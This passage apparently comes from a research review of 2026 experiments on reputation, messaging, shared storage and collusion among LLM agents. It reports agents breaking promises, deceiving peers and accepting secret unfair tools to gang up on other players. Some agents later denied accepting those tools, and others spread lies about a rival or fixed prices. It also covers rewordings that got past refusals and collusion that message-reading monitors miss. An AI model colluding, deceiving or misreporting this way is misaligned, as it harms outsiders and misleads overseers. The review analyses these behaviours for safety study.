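An agent may also escape a bad record by taking a new name, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls whitewashing. Distrusting newcomers makes this less attractive, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick showed.

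In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, an agent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperative partner. If it then takes a new name and everyone cooperates with newcomers, it loses nothing. If everyone defects against newcomers for one round, it loses 1.6 points, which is still less than it gained. If they defect for two rounds, it loses 2.88 points and its original defection becomes unprofitable, but every honest newcomer must go through the same two rounds.

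Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the same choice for agents that sell services. In simplified form, an agent stays honest if

*g* ≤ *L* + *k* + *s*

where *g* is what it could take by cheating now, *L* is the future income it would lose by starting again with a poor reputation, *k* is the direct cost of starting again and *s* is any deposit it would forfeit. A better reputation raises *L*, which encourages honesty. It also raises *g*, because clients trust a well-regarded agent with more money. An agent might therefore behave well for a long time and cheat once it has enough to steal. A deposit counters this without requiring anyone to distrust newcomers, although it makes honest business more expensive.

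The behavior of existing LLM agents may make whitewashing even more attractive. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. At those rates, a defector would gain by wiping its record, and even a cooperator might. But the partners without a history were all in the first round, when no agent had one. The models might be more suspicious of a lone newcomer among established agents, and none of these experiments tested this by letting an agent drop its name.

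Some proposals would make new names less useful rather than more expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by tracing payments between it and the sellers a buyer already trusts. Invented customers that pay only each other add nothing to the rating. The researchers tested the method on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, with simulated attackers. Manipulating ratings cost the attackers 20% of what the 813 buyers in the test had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method that relies on similarities between customers. The average payment was only about nine cents, so the test provides little evidence about markets where the profit from one fraud could cover the cost of years of good behaviour. Honest new sellers also start without any of the payment links that the rating needs.

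Reid and colleagues suggest tying every agent to a verified person, who could hold at most one root credential. A reputation service could then ignore praise from several agents that belong to the same owner, and an agent's bad record could carry over to its owner's next agent.

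## Experiments with open messages and shared storage

Agents can better judge a peer if someone keeps a record of its past conduct. They can also tell each other what they are about to do, or leave work in shared storage. In some experiments this was enough for agents to coordinate with peers they knew nothing about, and in one they coordinated without being told they had peers. Open messages did much less to make agents honest than to help them coordinate.

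### A one-word broadcast

In the Stag Hunt, a standard coordination game, players do best if they all take the same risk. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents simultaneously choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each agent earned 10 points if all four chose the stag, but stag hunters earned nothing if anyone chose the hare. A hare hunter always earned 3 points.

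Hunting the stag is worthwhile on average only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three other agents will join in. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to choose the stag.

In groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), no agent chose the stag without messages. When each agent first broadcast a single word of its choice, agents chose the stag 96.7% of the time. In groups made up of two pairs, each from one model family, messages raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%. The published prompts don't mention model families, so related models may have chosen the stag more often without messages because they reason alike.

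This was an easy test for cheap talk. If others believe an agent's promise to hunt the stag, the agent does best by keeping it. Lying gains nothing, because a hare is worth 3 points whatever the others do. The prompt also helped by including a request for a word that would "help you coordinate with others", a hint missing from the version without messages.

Madmoun and Lahlou tested messages in a game with more conflict, a ten-round public goods game in which agents could pay to punish each other. With a message before each round, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. If those percentages are shares of the agents' tokens, punishment cost each agent about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou think agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

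When the experimenters multiplied contributions by 4 instead of 1.6, agents that could talk contributed everything. But with four players, each player then got back a full token for every token they put in, so contributing no longer reduced a player's own payoff.

### False words and hidden neighbours

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) replaced one of the four Stag Hunt players with a script that always announced "stag" and then hunted the hare. Without the script, the four models caught the stag in 77% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the script made a catch impossible, because the rules require all four players to hunt the stag.

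The three real agents hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always stopped hunting the stag permanently after the first betrayal, and earned 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying and earned 0.45. After four failed rounds, one Qwen agent still took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of "growing trust".

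The agents could see what each player had said and then done, so they could tell whom to distrust, but the rules didn't let them hunt without that player. In a game where they could have replaced the player, the same information might have saved cooperation.

The script's lies were sabotage rather than exploitation, since it would have earned its 3 points without them. A second script, which hunted the hare only half the time, earned 2.64 points per round, while the real agents earned 2.37. El Mir and colleagues call the difference a premium for deception, but the script could have earned 3 by always hunting the hare.

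They then removed the scripts and limited whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw the words of its two neighbours. In a star, one central agent saw every agent's word, and the others saw only the central agent's. Only some prompts explained these limits.

| Words an agent could see | Stag caught: prompt described visibility | Stag caught: prompt did not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
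| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The central agent's (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues infer that agents cooperate less because they know that some messages are hidden from them and start to worry about players they can't see. The prompts allow simpler explanations. Prompts that described the layout also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts omitted the number of players and the past actions of players whose messages the agent couldn't see, so an agent in the silent ring may not have realised that a fourth player existed.

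In the top row, success differed by 30 percentage points depending on the wording, even though every agent saw every word. A prompt that described the layout without any instructions about safety would be a better test of disclosure.

### Messages made only of numbers

Preventing agents from using words might stop them from coordinating. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents send each other only ten numbers before choosing their moves. They ran 26,880 games with pairs of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3, including comparison games with ordinary language or no messages. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; a two-player Stag Hunt; Snowdrift, in which each player would rather let the other clear a blocked road; and Harmony, in which cooperating is always best. The prompts made each agent either "cooperative" or "selfish".

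All four models built their messages from a few numbers, often taken from the payoffs. In Snowdrift, players earn 3 each if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. In the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and the selfish agent replied with ten 5s. The cooperative agent then cooperated and the selfish agent defected, so the messages look like announcements of their moves. But in the Stag Hunt, 18 games had an identical exchange of 4s and 3s, and the cooperative agent cooperated in nine of them and defected in the other nine.

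To find out whether receivers used the numbers, Buscemi and colleagues tested for a link between an agent's move and the number it had received most often. They tested each combination of model, game and personalities separately. In one-round games, the link was statistically significant in 21 of 60 combinations when the prompt asked for a message, in 23 of 57 when it asked only for random numbers, and in 0 of 53 when a computer program supplied random numbers instead. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each case.

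A link between the message an agent received and its move doesn't prove that the agent acted on the message. The second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's, so it could have echoed them. If the first agent was already inclined to cooperate, sent 3s and got 3s back, its move would match the message it received even if it ignored that message. A comparison with numbers from a program would not reveal this problem, because those numbers can't echo an agent's message.

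The effects on cooperation varied so much between models that they are hard to generalize from. Selfish Claude Haiku pairs cooperated 53% of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma when they exchanged decimal numbers, and 2% when they wrote in English. In the last of ten rounds, selfish DeepSeek pairs cooperated 96% of the time across all the numerical conditions and 18% in English. GPT-4o pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent cooperated more when they used language, at 53% compared with 19% when they used numbers.

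Messages in English even reduced cooperation between these mixed GPT-4o pairs in one-round Stag Hunt games, from 52% without messages to 35% with them. The prompt told agents to stay in character and be convincing, so a selfish agent may have announced its selfishness. Messages helped Madmoun and Lahlou's agents, which had no such roles to play.

In an earlier version of the study, Buscemi and colleagues called the numbers covert communication. They now call them instructed signals, which is more accurate because the agents sent them on request. The experiment shows that agents can send structured messages through a narrow channel, but not that they would do so unprompted.

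### Shared storage without messages

Agents can coordinate without a message channel if one finds what another has left behind. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a short arithmetic task each and a shared place to save intermediate results. Each prompt described this store as part of the agent's own workspace, meant to avoid repeating work on long assignments, and did not mention other agents.

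Each agent had up to 20 steps, in which it could list the names of saved entries, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. Entries didn't show who wrote them. Two agents could finish their tasks alone, while the other two each held half of one calculation. In a run with GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to find `C_B`, the sum of the digits of 861298, and then report `C_A` times `C_B`. Its task didn't say how to find `C_A`. Agent 2 had the number needed to find `C_A`, 659838, but not the one needed to find `C_B`.

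| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store, which is empty | Lists the store, which is empty |
| 1 | Saves `C_B` = 34 | Saves `C_A` = 39 |
| 2 | Lists `C_B`, `eighth_term`, `C_A` | Lists `C_B`, `eighth_term`, `C_A` |
| 3 | Reads `C_A` and gets 39 | Reads `C_B` and gets 34 |
| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

Both answers were correct, and the run took less than three minutes. The other two agents had each been asked for the eighth term of a different sequence, and both saved their result as `eighth_term`. Agent 3's value, 77, overwrote agent 1's. When agent 1 read the entry back, it noted that 77 was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

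Abrahamsson and colleagues then made two changes separately, giving each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one and removing a clause that told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". A second researcher, who had rebuilt the software from a written description, ran the same tests. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 for GPT-6 Astra, with the original software first and the rebuilt version second.

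| Store | Told to check again | An agent read another's entry | Both halves solved | An agent with half the calculation saved something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50, 50 | 49, 47 | 50, 50 |
| Shared | No | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 28, 23 |
| Private | Yes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Private | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 27, 20 |

With private stores, the pair could have succeeded only by guessing, so the zeros are unsurprising, but they confirm that the agents had no other way to get the missing number.

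The effect of the recheck clause is more striking because the clause doesn't mention other agents. Every agent with half a calculation looked in the store at the start, when it was empty. With the clause, 99 of 100 such agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt version looked again after their partner had saved its half. Without the clause, none looked again. The clause also made agents more likely to save their own half.

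Other models responded less clearly. With GPT-5.4 mini in the original software, removing the clause cut the number of runs in which an agent read another agent's entry from 33 to 11 out of 50. Removing it made little difference in the rebuilt version. There, the model often returned several commands at once and the software rejected them, which left only 29 usable runs in one condition and 39 in the other. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely read another agent's entry with or without the clause.

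Such differences arose mainly because some models rarely saved their work. In the main study of nine models, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents with half a calculation saved nothing in 100 runs of the original software, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents saved something in only 9 of 50. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents saved something in every usable run. Agents that don't save their own work may still use what they find in the store. When the researchers put the missing numbers there beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved both halves in all 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48.

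The agents coordinated without visible identities. They didn't know who had written an entry, or even that other agents could write entries. They relied on names for pieces of work. Both tasks mentioned `C_A` and `C_B`, so each agent knew what to call its result and what to look for. In the main study's original runs, 396 of 615 cross-agent reads used a name from the task text. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and told agents to choose their own names for entries, GPT-6 Astra solved both halves in only 13 of 50 runs, though other changes may have contributed to the drop.

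All four agents in a run were also copies of one model. Agents running on different models might choose different names for the same result, much as Gemini and GPT-5.2 disagreed about what a light meant in Hayler and colleagues' game.

Not knowing who wrote an entry matters more when the entry is wrong. Agent 1 could reject the 77 because it could work out the answer itself, but Agents 0 and 2 could not check each other's numbers. A false value saved as `C_A` would probably have led to a wrong answer, and the store would not have shown who saved it.

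### Reading an entry and intending to communicate

Describing agents 0 and 2 as passing notes involves three claims, which Abrahamsson and colleagues separate: that an agent read another's entry, that the entry changed what the reader did, and that the entry's author wrote it for someone else to read. The logs show that agents read one another's entries. The private stores and the entries placed in advance show that the entries changed what agents did, because agents succeeded only when the missing number was available.

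The evidence doesn't support the third claim. Agents saved their results about as often in private stores as in shared ones, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. But the agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so this comparison can't show what they would write if they knew that others were reading.

The agents' recorded reasoning is consistent with this. Of 381 agents that held half a calculation and read another agent's entry, 21 mentioned another party. For instance, one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent expected the store to contain a value "from another worker". Twenty of the 21 mentioned another party before seeing any other agent's entry, so they had probably guessed from the wording of the task that one was involved. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in this group mentioned anyone else. They seem to have looked up `C_A` as they would any variable.

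Some reads were accidental rather than attempts to find missing information. In the rebuilt version with new wording, GPT-5 nano agents read other agents' entries 76 times. In 61 of these cases, the agent was returning to a name it had used itself, often a generic one like `calc` or `temp`, whose value another agent had overwritten. It would be a mistake for a monitor to count these reads as cooperation, and a bigger mistake to treat them as collusion.

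Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores for agents that are not supposed to share information, and a log of who wrote each entry for agents that are. The operator can keep this log hidden from the agents. The log would show how information moved between agents, but establishing what the writers intended would require an experiment that varied what they knew about their readers.

### Open talk without honesty or restraint

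Agents in the Stag Hunt had no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents publicly commit to an action, then let them privately take a different one. It found that leading models easily break such promises out of self-interest.

Agents may also mislead peers that share their goals. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and talked freely. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The researchers classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 21.65% when competitive and 19.31% when mixed.

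The lower rate for competitive agents doesn't mean they were more trustworthy, since they talked less and hoarded resources. Most deception by aligned agents showed no sign of a plan beforehand, while competitive agents usually planned theirs. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with a plan to deceive, agents withheld information and sent no deceptive messages, so somebody reading a public log would find nothing false in those rounds.

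Invented claims also became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. Scarcity may therefore affect what agents say as well as what they take. This is another reason to vary the budget separately from the signatures in an experiment like snats's.

Agents that communicate honestly may still defect. Anthropic reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could communicate, which sharply reduced their rewards. It attributes this to how similarly the agents behaved. It gives no figures and no comparison with agents that couldn't communicate, so the result doesn't show whether communication helped them converge on defection or only failed to prevent it.

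Having no channel can be just as damaging. In another Anthropic test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. An agent that slowed down alone would only have lost its place, and it had no way to propose that everyone slow down.

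Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how readily the model collaborates. Anthropic doesn't report running the queue test with a forum. In Hansen and colleagues' Energy Society, removing a discussion phase made agents choose the same job more often, which supports using a forum when agents mainly need to avoid interfering with each other.

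A forum's benefits are hard to measure even where agents use it productively. Anthropic gave 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The connected agents also used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, the two groups found flaws at about the same rate per token. The forum did let agents build tools and specialise, and the two groups found only 12 of the same flaws.

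### Limits on talk and views of other agents' progress

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the effects of giving agents more to say and giving them more to see. The experiments used four models, each with two kinds of prompt. One gave the agent a basic persona, and the other added advice from research on teamwork, such as keeping track of what teammates know.

In the game DayTrader, three agents repeatedly chose between investing for themselves and investing in a shared pool with higher total returns. Each round's top earner received a bonus, which gave agents a reason to compete. In the restricted version, an agent had to take at least five actions between messages. The table shows the share of investments that went to the pool.

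| Model | Persona only: normal → restricted talk | With teamwork advice: normal → restricted talk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.2% → 0% | 82.9% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% → 0% | 56.8% → 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% → 0% | 3.7% → 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 83.1% → 6.7% |

When messaging was restricted, Qwen agents with teamwork advice cooperated more, and two other combinations of model and advice had already been at zero cooperation. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that cooperation fell across all four models. The large drops for Llama and Claude suggest that some groups need frequent talk to keep cooperating. But GPT-5.5 agents barely used the pool even with normal messaging. In one failed run, agents used the discussion to confirm that they would all invest for themselves.

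To test visibility, the researchers gave agents in a trading game a live view of each other's money, production and orders. Agents accepted a larger share of proposed trades in seven of eight combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.5 agents with a basic persona, for example, accepted 55%, up from 13.6%. Their average wealth hardly changed, from 335 to 331. Average wealth rose in some of the other combinations and fell in others.

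Visibility was more useful when it exposed mistakes that an agent could correct. In a map task, a guide agent described a route and another agent drew it. When the guide could watch the drawing, accuracy improved in six of the eight combinations of model and persona. With the basic persona, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98, but Qwen's fell from 0.52 to 0.23.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. In a third task, three agents voted on the best candidate, and every reported accuracy was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, as would be expected if each condition were run only once.

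That task is known as a hidden profile. The facts that everyone has favour the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only if members share what they alone know. Anthropic ran a larger version with groups of four Claude agents and 400 episodes per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents could talk freely, but most groups failed to share the decisive facts or to act on them.

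## Experiments with private channels and alliances against others

Most of the channels described so far were open to the whole group. Private channels seem better suited to collusion, and agents in several experiments used them to collude, often without being told to. But agents also colluded where outsiders could see what they were doing, and most of these experiments can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra way to talk.

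### Offering agents an unfair tool

In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would join a secret alliance. In games among four agents, they offered one agent a tool that it could share with one other player. The tool gave both partners either a private message channel or secret strategic hints. They told the agent that the game's designer had chosen to provide the tool, that it would help the partners outscore or eliminate the others, and that it was "unfair to other players". The agent had to either refuse the tool or accept it and name a partner.

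The chosen partner then received an invitation, which it could refuse. The tool became active only if both agreed, and the remaining players never learned that it existed. The published invitation promised an "unbeatable advantage" and claimed that the alliance would keep the partner's source code alive, although nothing in the games threatened anyone's code. It also listed commitments, such as never challenging the other agent's plays, and didn't call the tool unfair. This wording makes an invitation harder to refuse than an offer, so the two acceptance rates don't measure quite the same thing.

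One of the games, Liar's Bar, is about bluffing. Each round has a target card, such as queens. A player puts one to three cards face down and claims that they all match the target, and only the next player may challenge the claim. If the challenge exposes a bluff, the bluffer loses, and otherwise the challenger does. The loser fires at itself with a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet, so its risk of elimination rises from one in six on the first shot to certainty on the sixth.

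In the other game, Cleanup, agents move around a small grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples stop growing when a river becomes too polluted. Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns no points directly. An agent can also "zap" a neighbour to freeze it for five steps.

### How the wording changed the answer

Zeng and Rudzicz made these offers to twelve models: four small open-weight models, four larger open-weight models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They offered each tool 500 times to each small model and 100 times to each of the others. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time and accepted every invitation. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer and invitation.

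The researchers then reworded the offer in five ways without changing what the tool did. Two models had refused the original offer, and the table shows how often they accepted each version.

| Wording of the offer | Claude: channel | Claude: hints | Qwen: channel | Qwen: hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral, with no mention of unfairness or fighting others | 100% | 49% | 58% | 90% |
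| No mention of the game's designer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No use of the word "unfair" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Ethical objections listed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethical objections and possible penalties listed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zeng and Rudzicz infer that the refusals depended more on warning signs in the text than on what the tool did. They point out that someone who wanted agents to collude would be unlikely to label the tool unfair. But the neutral offer also left out what the tool was for, describing it as a private channel, unknown to the other players, that would help two partners coordinate. An agent that accepts a private chat hasn't necessarily agreed to harm anyone. Qwen's response to the hints is better evidence for their view, because the offer it accepted 86% of the time still mentioned fighting and eliminating other players.

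When the researchers offered similar help that was open to every player, Qwen always refused it. Claude always refused a tool for analysing the game but accepted one for general advice 37% of the time. Both models refused this fair help more often than secret help, so they weren't simply accepting anything that sounded neutral. They may have refused it because help that everyone receives gives nobody an advantage.

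Listing ethical objections in the offer made the larger models refuse almost every time. The small models were less responsive, and Mistral-7B still accepted 81% of offers with ethical objections and 42% of those that also listed penalties. Objections had less effect once an agent had already agreed. When the researchers offered the channel ten times in one conversation, with a stronger moral objection each time, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 40%, while Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time. Claude received arguments for accepting rather than objections, and refused every time.

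When the models were asked for their reasons, GPT-4.1 called the tool unfair in 36 of 40 explanations for accepting it, and Claude did so in 35 of 40 explanations for refusing it. The offer described the tool as unfair, so this shows little more than that both models had read the offer. GPT-4.1 always cited winning or survival, and in a quarter of cases added that other players might get the same tool later, while Claude always cited fairness or the integrity of the game.

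Newer models don't reliably refuse either. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the openly unfair hints in 68% of offers, averaged over several phrasings. Zeng and Rudzicz also report that an agent may later deny having accepted a tool, even though the system recorded the acceptance and the agent can still use it. They recommend checking system records instead of asking the agent.

### Choosing a partner by name

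An agent that accepted the offer had to pick one of three other players as its partner, so the experiment also shows how agents use identities to choose an accomplice. The last column of the table combines the agent's answer to the offer, its choice of partner, and that partner's answer.

| Agent and tool | Accepted the offer | Chose Claude, if it accepted | Offers that led to an alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
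| GPT-4.1, channel | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, hints | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, channel | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hints | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, channel | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hints | 98% | 1% | 97% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were willing to collude but usually chose the one model that wouldn't. Gemini nearly always chose GPT-4.1, which always agreed.

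List order can't explain these preferences, because the researchers shuffled the candidates before every offer. The published list for the small models shows each candidate as a first name followed by its model, such as "Quinn (qwen2.5-7b)". Each name always went with the same model, so an agent could have been responding to either. Zeng and Rudzicz acknowledge that they didn't test the names separately.

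GPT-4.1's explanations suggest that the model mattered more. One described "Claude-4.5" as likely to be logical and strategic, and 17 of 40 assessed a partner's ability or compatibility. The published excerpts refer to what the model is generally like, and none mentions anything Claude had done in a game. GPT-4.1 was apparently relying on a group label, which did not help it predict whether Claude would cheat. Swapping the labels, as Del Giudice and colleagues did in their voting games, would show whether the choice follows the label.

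Zeng and Rudzicz also suggest that models prefer their own family, since Llama-3-8B always chose Llama-3.1-8B as its partner for the channel. But Llama-3.1-8B didn't show this preference consistently. It chose Llama-3-8B in 53% of cases for the channel but in only 19% for the hints, for which it preferred Mistral.

One agent that refuses can therefore prevent many alliances. But this protection depended on the experiment's rule that each agent could choose a partner only once. If GPT-4.1 had been able to ask another agent after Claude refused, it would have found a willing partner at once. An agent that refuses might also protect outsiders by warning them that another player wants to cheat, but Claude had no open channel for doing so.

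### Gains for allies and losses for outsiders

Zeng and Rudzicz measured the consequences of alliances only among the four small models. For each tool, they ran three series of 50 Liar's Bar games and introduced the tool in game 20. In Cleanup, they ran three series of 20 games and introduced the channel in game 5 and the hints in game 10. The table gives average scores per game before and after the tool arrived. The last column gives the same outsiders' scores over the same games in series without any tool.

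| Game and tool | Allies | Outsiders | Outsiders, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.3 → 31.8 | 3.0 → 3.1 | 3.9 → 3.9 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.9 → 21.9 | 2.4 → 3.1 | 3.9 → 3.9 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.8 → 5.9 | 5.5 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 5.8 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.4 → 6.6 | 6.2 → 0.1 | 5.8 → 6.3 |

In Liar's Bar, the allies' scores tripled with the channel. The outsiders fell far behind, but their own average barely changed, from 3.0 points before the tool was introduced to 3.1 afterwards. Zeng and Rudzicz count them as harmed because players averaged 3.9 in games without tools, but the alliance doesn't explain that gap, since the outsiders were already scoring lower before they faced it. The allies could gain without lowering the outsiders' scores because the total number of points in Liar's Bar isn't fixed. For example, a player earns 2 points for emptying its hand unchallenged,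 so two allies that don't challenge each other's bluffs can both score more.

In Cleanup, by contrast, the outsiders lost almost all of their score, but the allies' scores didn't change significantly. With the channel, the four players' combined score fell from about 25 apples per game to about 12, so most of the apples that the outsiders would have collected went to no one. Zeng and Rudzicz define collusion as an arrangement in which the members gain and others lose, but neither game clearly shows both effects.

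The losses in Cleanup may also be largely due to the rules. In an earlier version of the paper, Zeng and Rudzicz wrote that the Cleanup offer included an "auto-success" clause and that the outsiders' collapse depended on it. In the revised version, they report the same scores but say the rules were the same with and without the tools. The allies zapped no more often after forming the alliance, at about 65% of their actions, so their zaps must have become more effective or shifted from each other to the outsiders. A guarantee of success would easily explain this. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of what agents can achieve by talking in secret.

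Of the 1,869 messages the allies sent through the channel in Liar's Bar, 80% revealed the sender's cards, 74% named an opponent to eliminate and 74% promised not to challenge the partner. After the channel opened, the allies challenged the previous player 31% of the time, down from 98%. Zeng and Rudzicz write that no prompt asked for the promises. But the invitation to share the hints required the partner never to challenge, and they say the channel invitation had the same structure. One ally justified its promise by citing "our alliance rules". The agents may have been following instructions they had already accepted rather than coming up with the pact themselves.

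These small models also sometimes confused the agents' names. The agent called Luke once agreed with its partner to "take down Lily and Luke". Names help allies agree on a victim only if the allies remember who each name refers to.

### Measuring collusion by regret

Competition gives agents an obvious reason to form alliances, but Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion in groups whose members were all supposed to work together. The agents discussed a plan for scheduling meetings, dividing software tasks or transferring hospital patients, and then each chose an action. Every set of choices produced a known score for each agent, so the researchers could calculate how far the group's total fell short of the best possible one, which they call regret.

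If agents A and B share a secret channel and C and D don't, for example, a low total doesn't show who benefited. The researchers therefore also calculated each agent's regret, which is the best score it could have reached by changing only its own choice, minus the score it got.

| Agent | Score | Best score from changing only its own choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
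| C | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus its own, or 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the best plan for all four would have earned 30 points, the group's regret is 30 − 26 = 4. A coalition can gain an advantage while barely affecting the total, or lower the total without gaining one.

Nakamura and colleagues compared groups that had only a public channel with groups in which two agents also had a secret one. In one version, the two agents had the same cooperative instructions as the other agents. In another, their instructions were to maximise their own combined reward. A separate model, GPT-5.4, rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

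| Change when two agents gained a secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour their pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without instructions, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the secret channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would rise only 1% of the time, so the count of 15 for agents instructed to favour their pair is much more convincing.

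An advantage may also come from ordinary teamwork. In one secret message, an agent without such instructions claimed a high-priority task that suited its skills, suggested another for its partner and proposed that they avoid duplicating work. Two agents that can talk more will probably divide their work better, and the outsiders might have done just as well with their own channel. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

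### Planning to collude and carrying it out

Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" for cases in which agents plan to collude but then often choose harmless actions. Some pairs also gained an advantage without saying anything that the judge considered collusive. Across the 19 models, the change in the pair's advantage had a weak negative correlation with the change in its collusion rating (−0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to favour the pair). With so few models, both values are compatible with no relationship. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag some plans that agents do not carry out and miss some pairs that gain at others' expense.

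A coalition's plan may fail because its members don't control anything important. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that supplied shared resources, and others contained only agents from departments of one hospital. When told to help themselves without reducing the total, coalitions with the supplier had an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for coalitions of departments. When told to harm the hospital system even at their own expense, coalitions with the supplier raised the whole group's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, from 0.04 to 0.09 in ordinary operation. Nakamura and colleagues recommend monitoring agents in such powerful positions more closely.

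Coalition members may also hinder each other. In the software task, the researchers told coalitions to use particular methods of persuasion on the other agents. Presenting bad choices as good advice usually helped the coalition. Claiming authority, or offering favours and then asking for something in return, sometimes backfired because the coalition's members all went after the same attractive task, which raised the coalition's regret to more than 2.5 times its usual level. The members could have used their private channel to avoid this, but they didn't always do so.

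In another test, several agents in the meeting task attacked a named agent's reputation by repeatedly telling the others that it would be away all week. The others' belief in the lie rose roughly in line with the number of liars. The group's total score suffered much less, so an operator watching only the total could miss the harm to that agent. When the liars each chose a different victim, their claims spread less effectively but did more damage to the schedule as a whole.

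Nakamura and colleagues tried auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims instead of trusting them. Both defences significantly reduced collusion, and neither requires removing the agents' names or their ability to talk privately.

### Fixing prices

Sellers have a reason to collude because they all earn more if none undercuts the others. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

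When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, and theory explains how it could work. Suppose *n* sellers share the buyers equally at a high price. A seller that undercuts slightly takes all the buyers for one round, which gains it *n* − 1 extra shares of the profit. If the others see this and sell at cost from then on, it loses one share in every later round. By the repeated-game condition used earlier, it does better to keep the price high if

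δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

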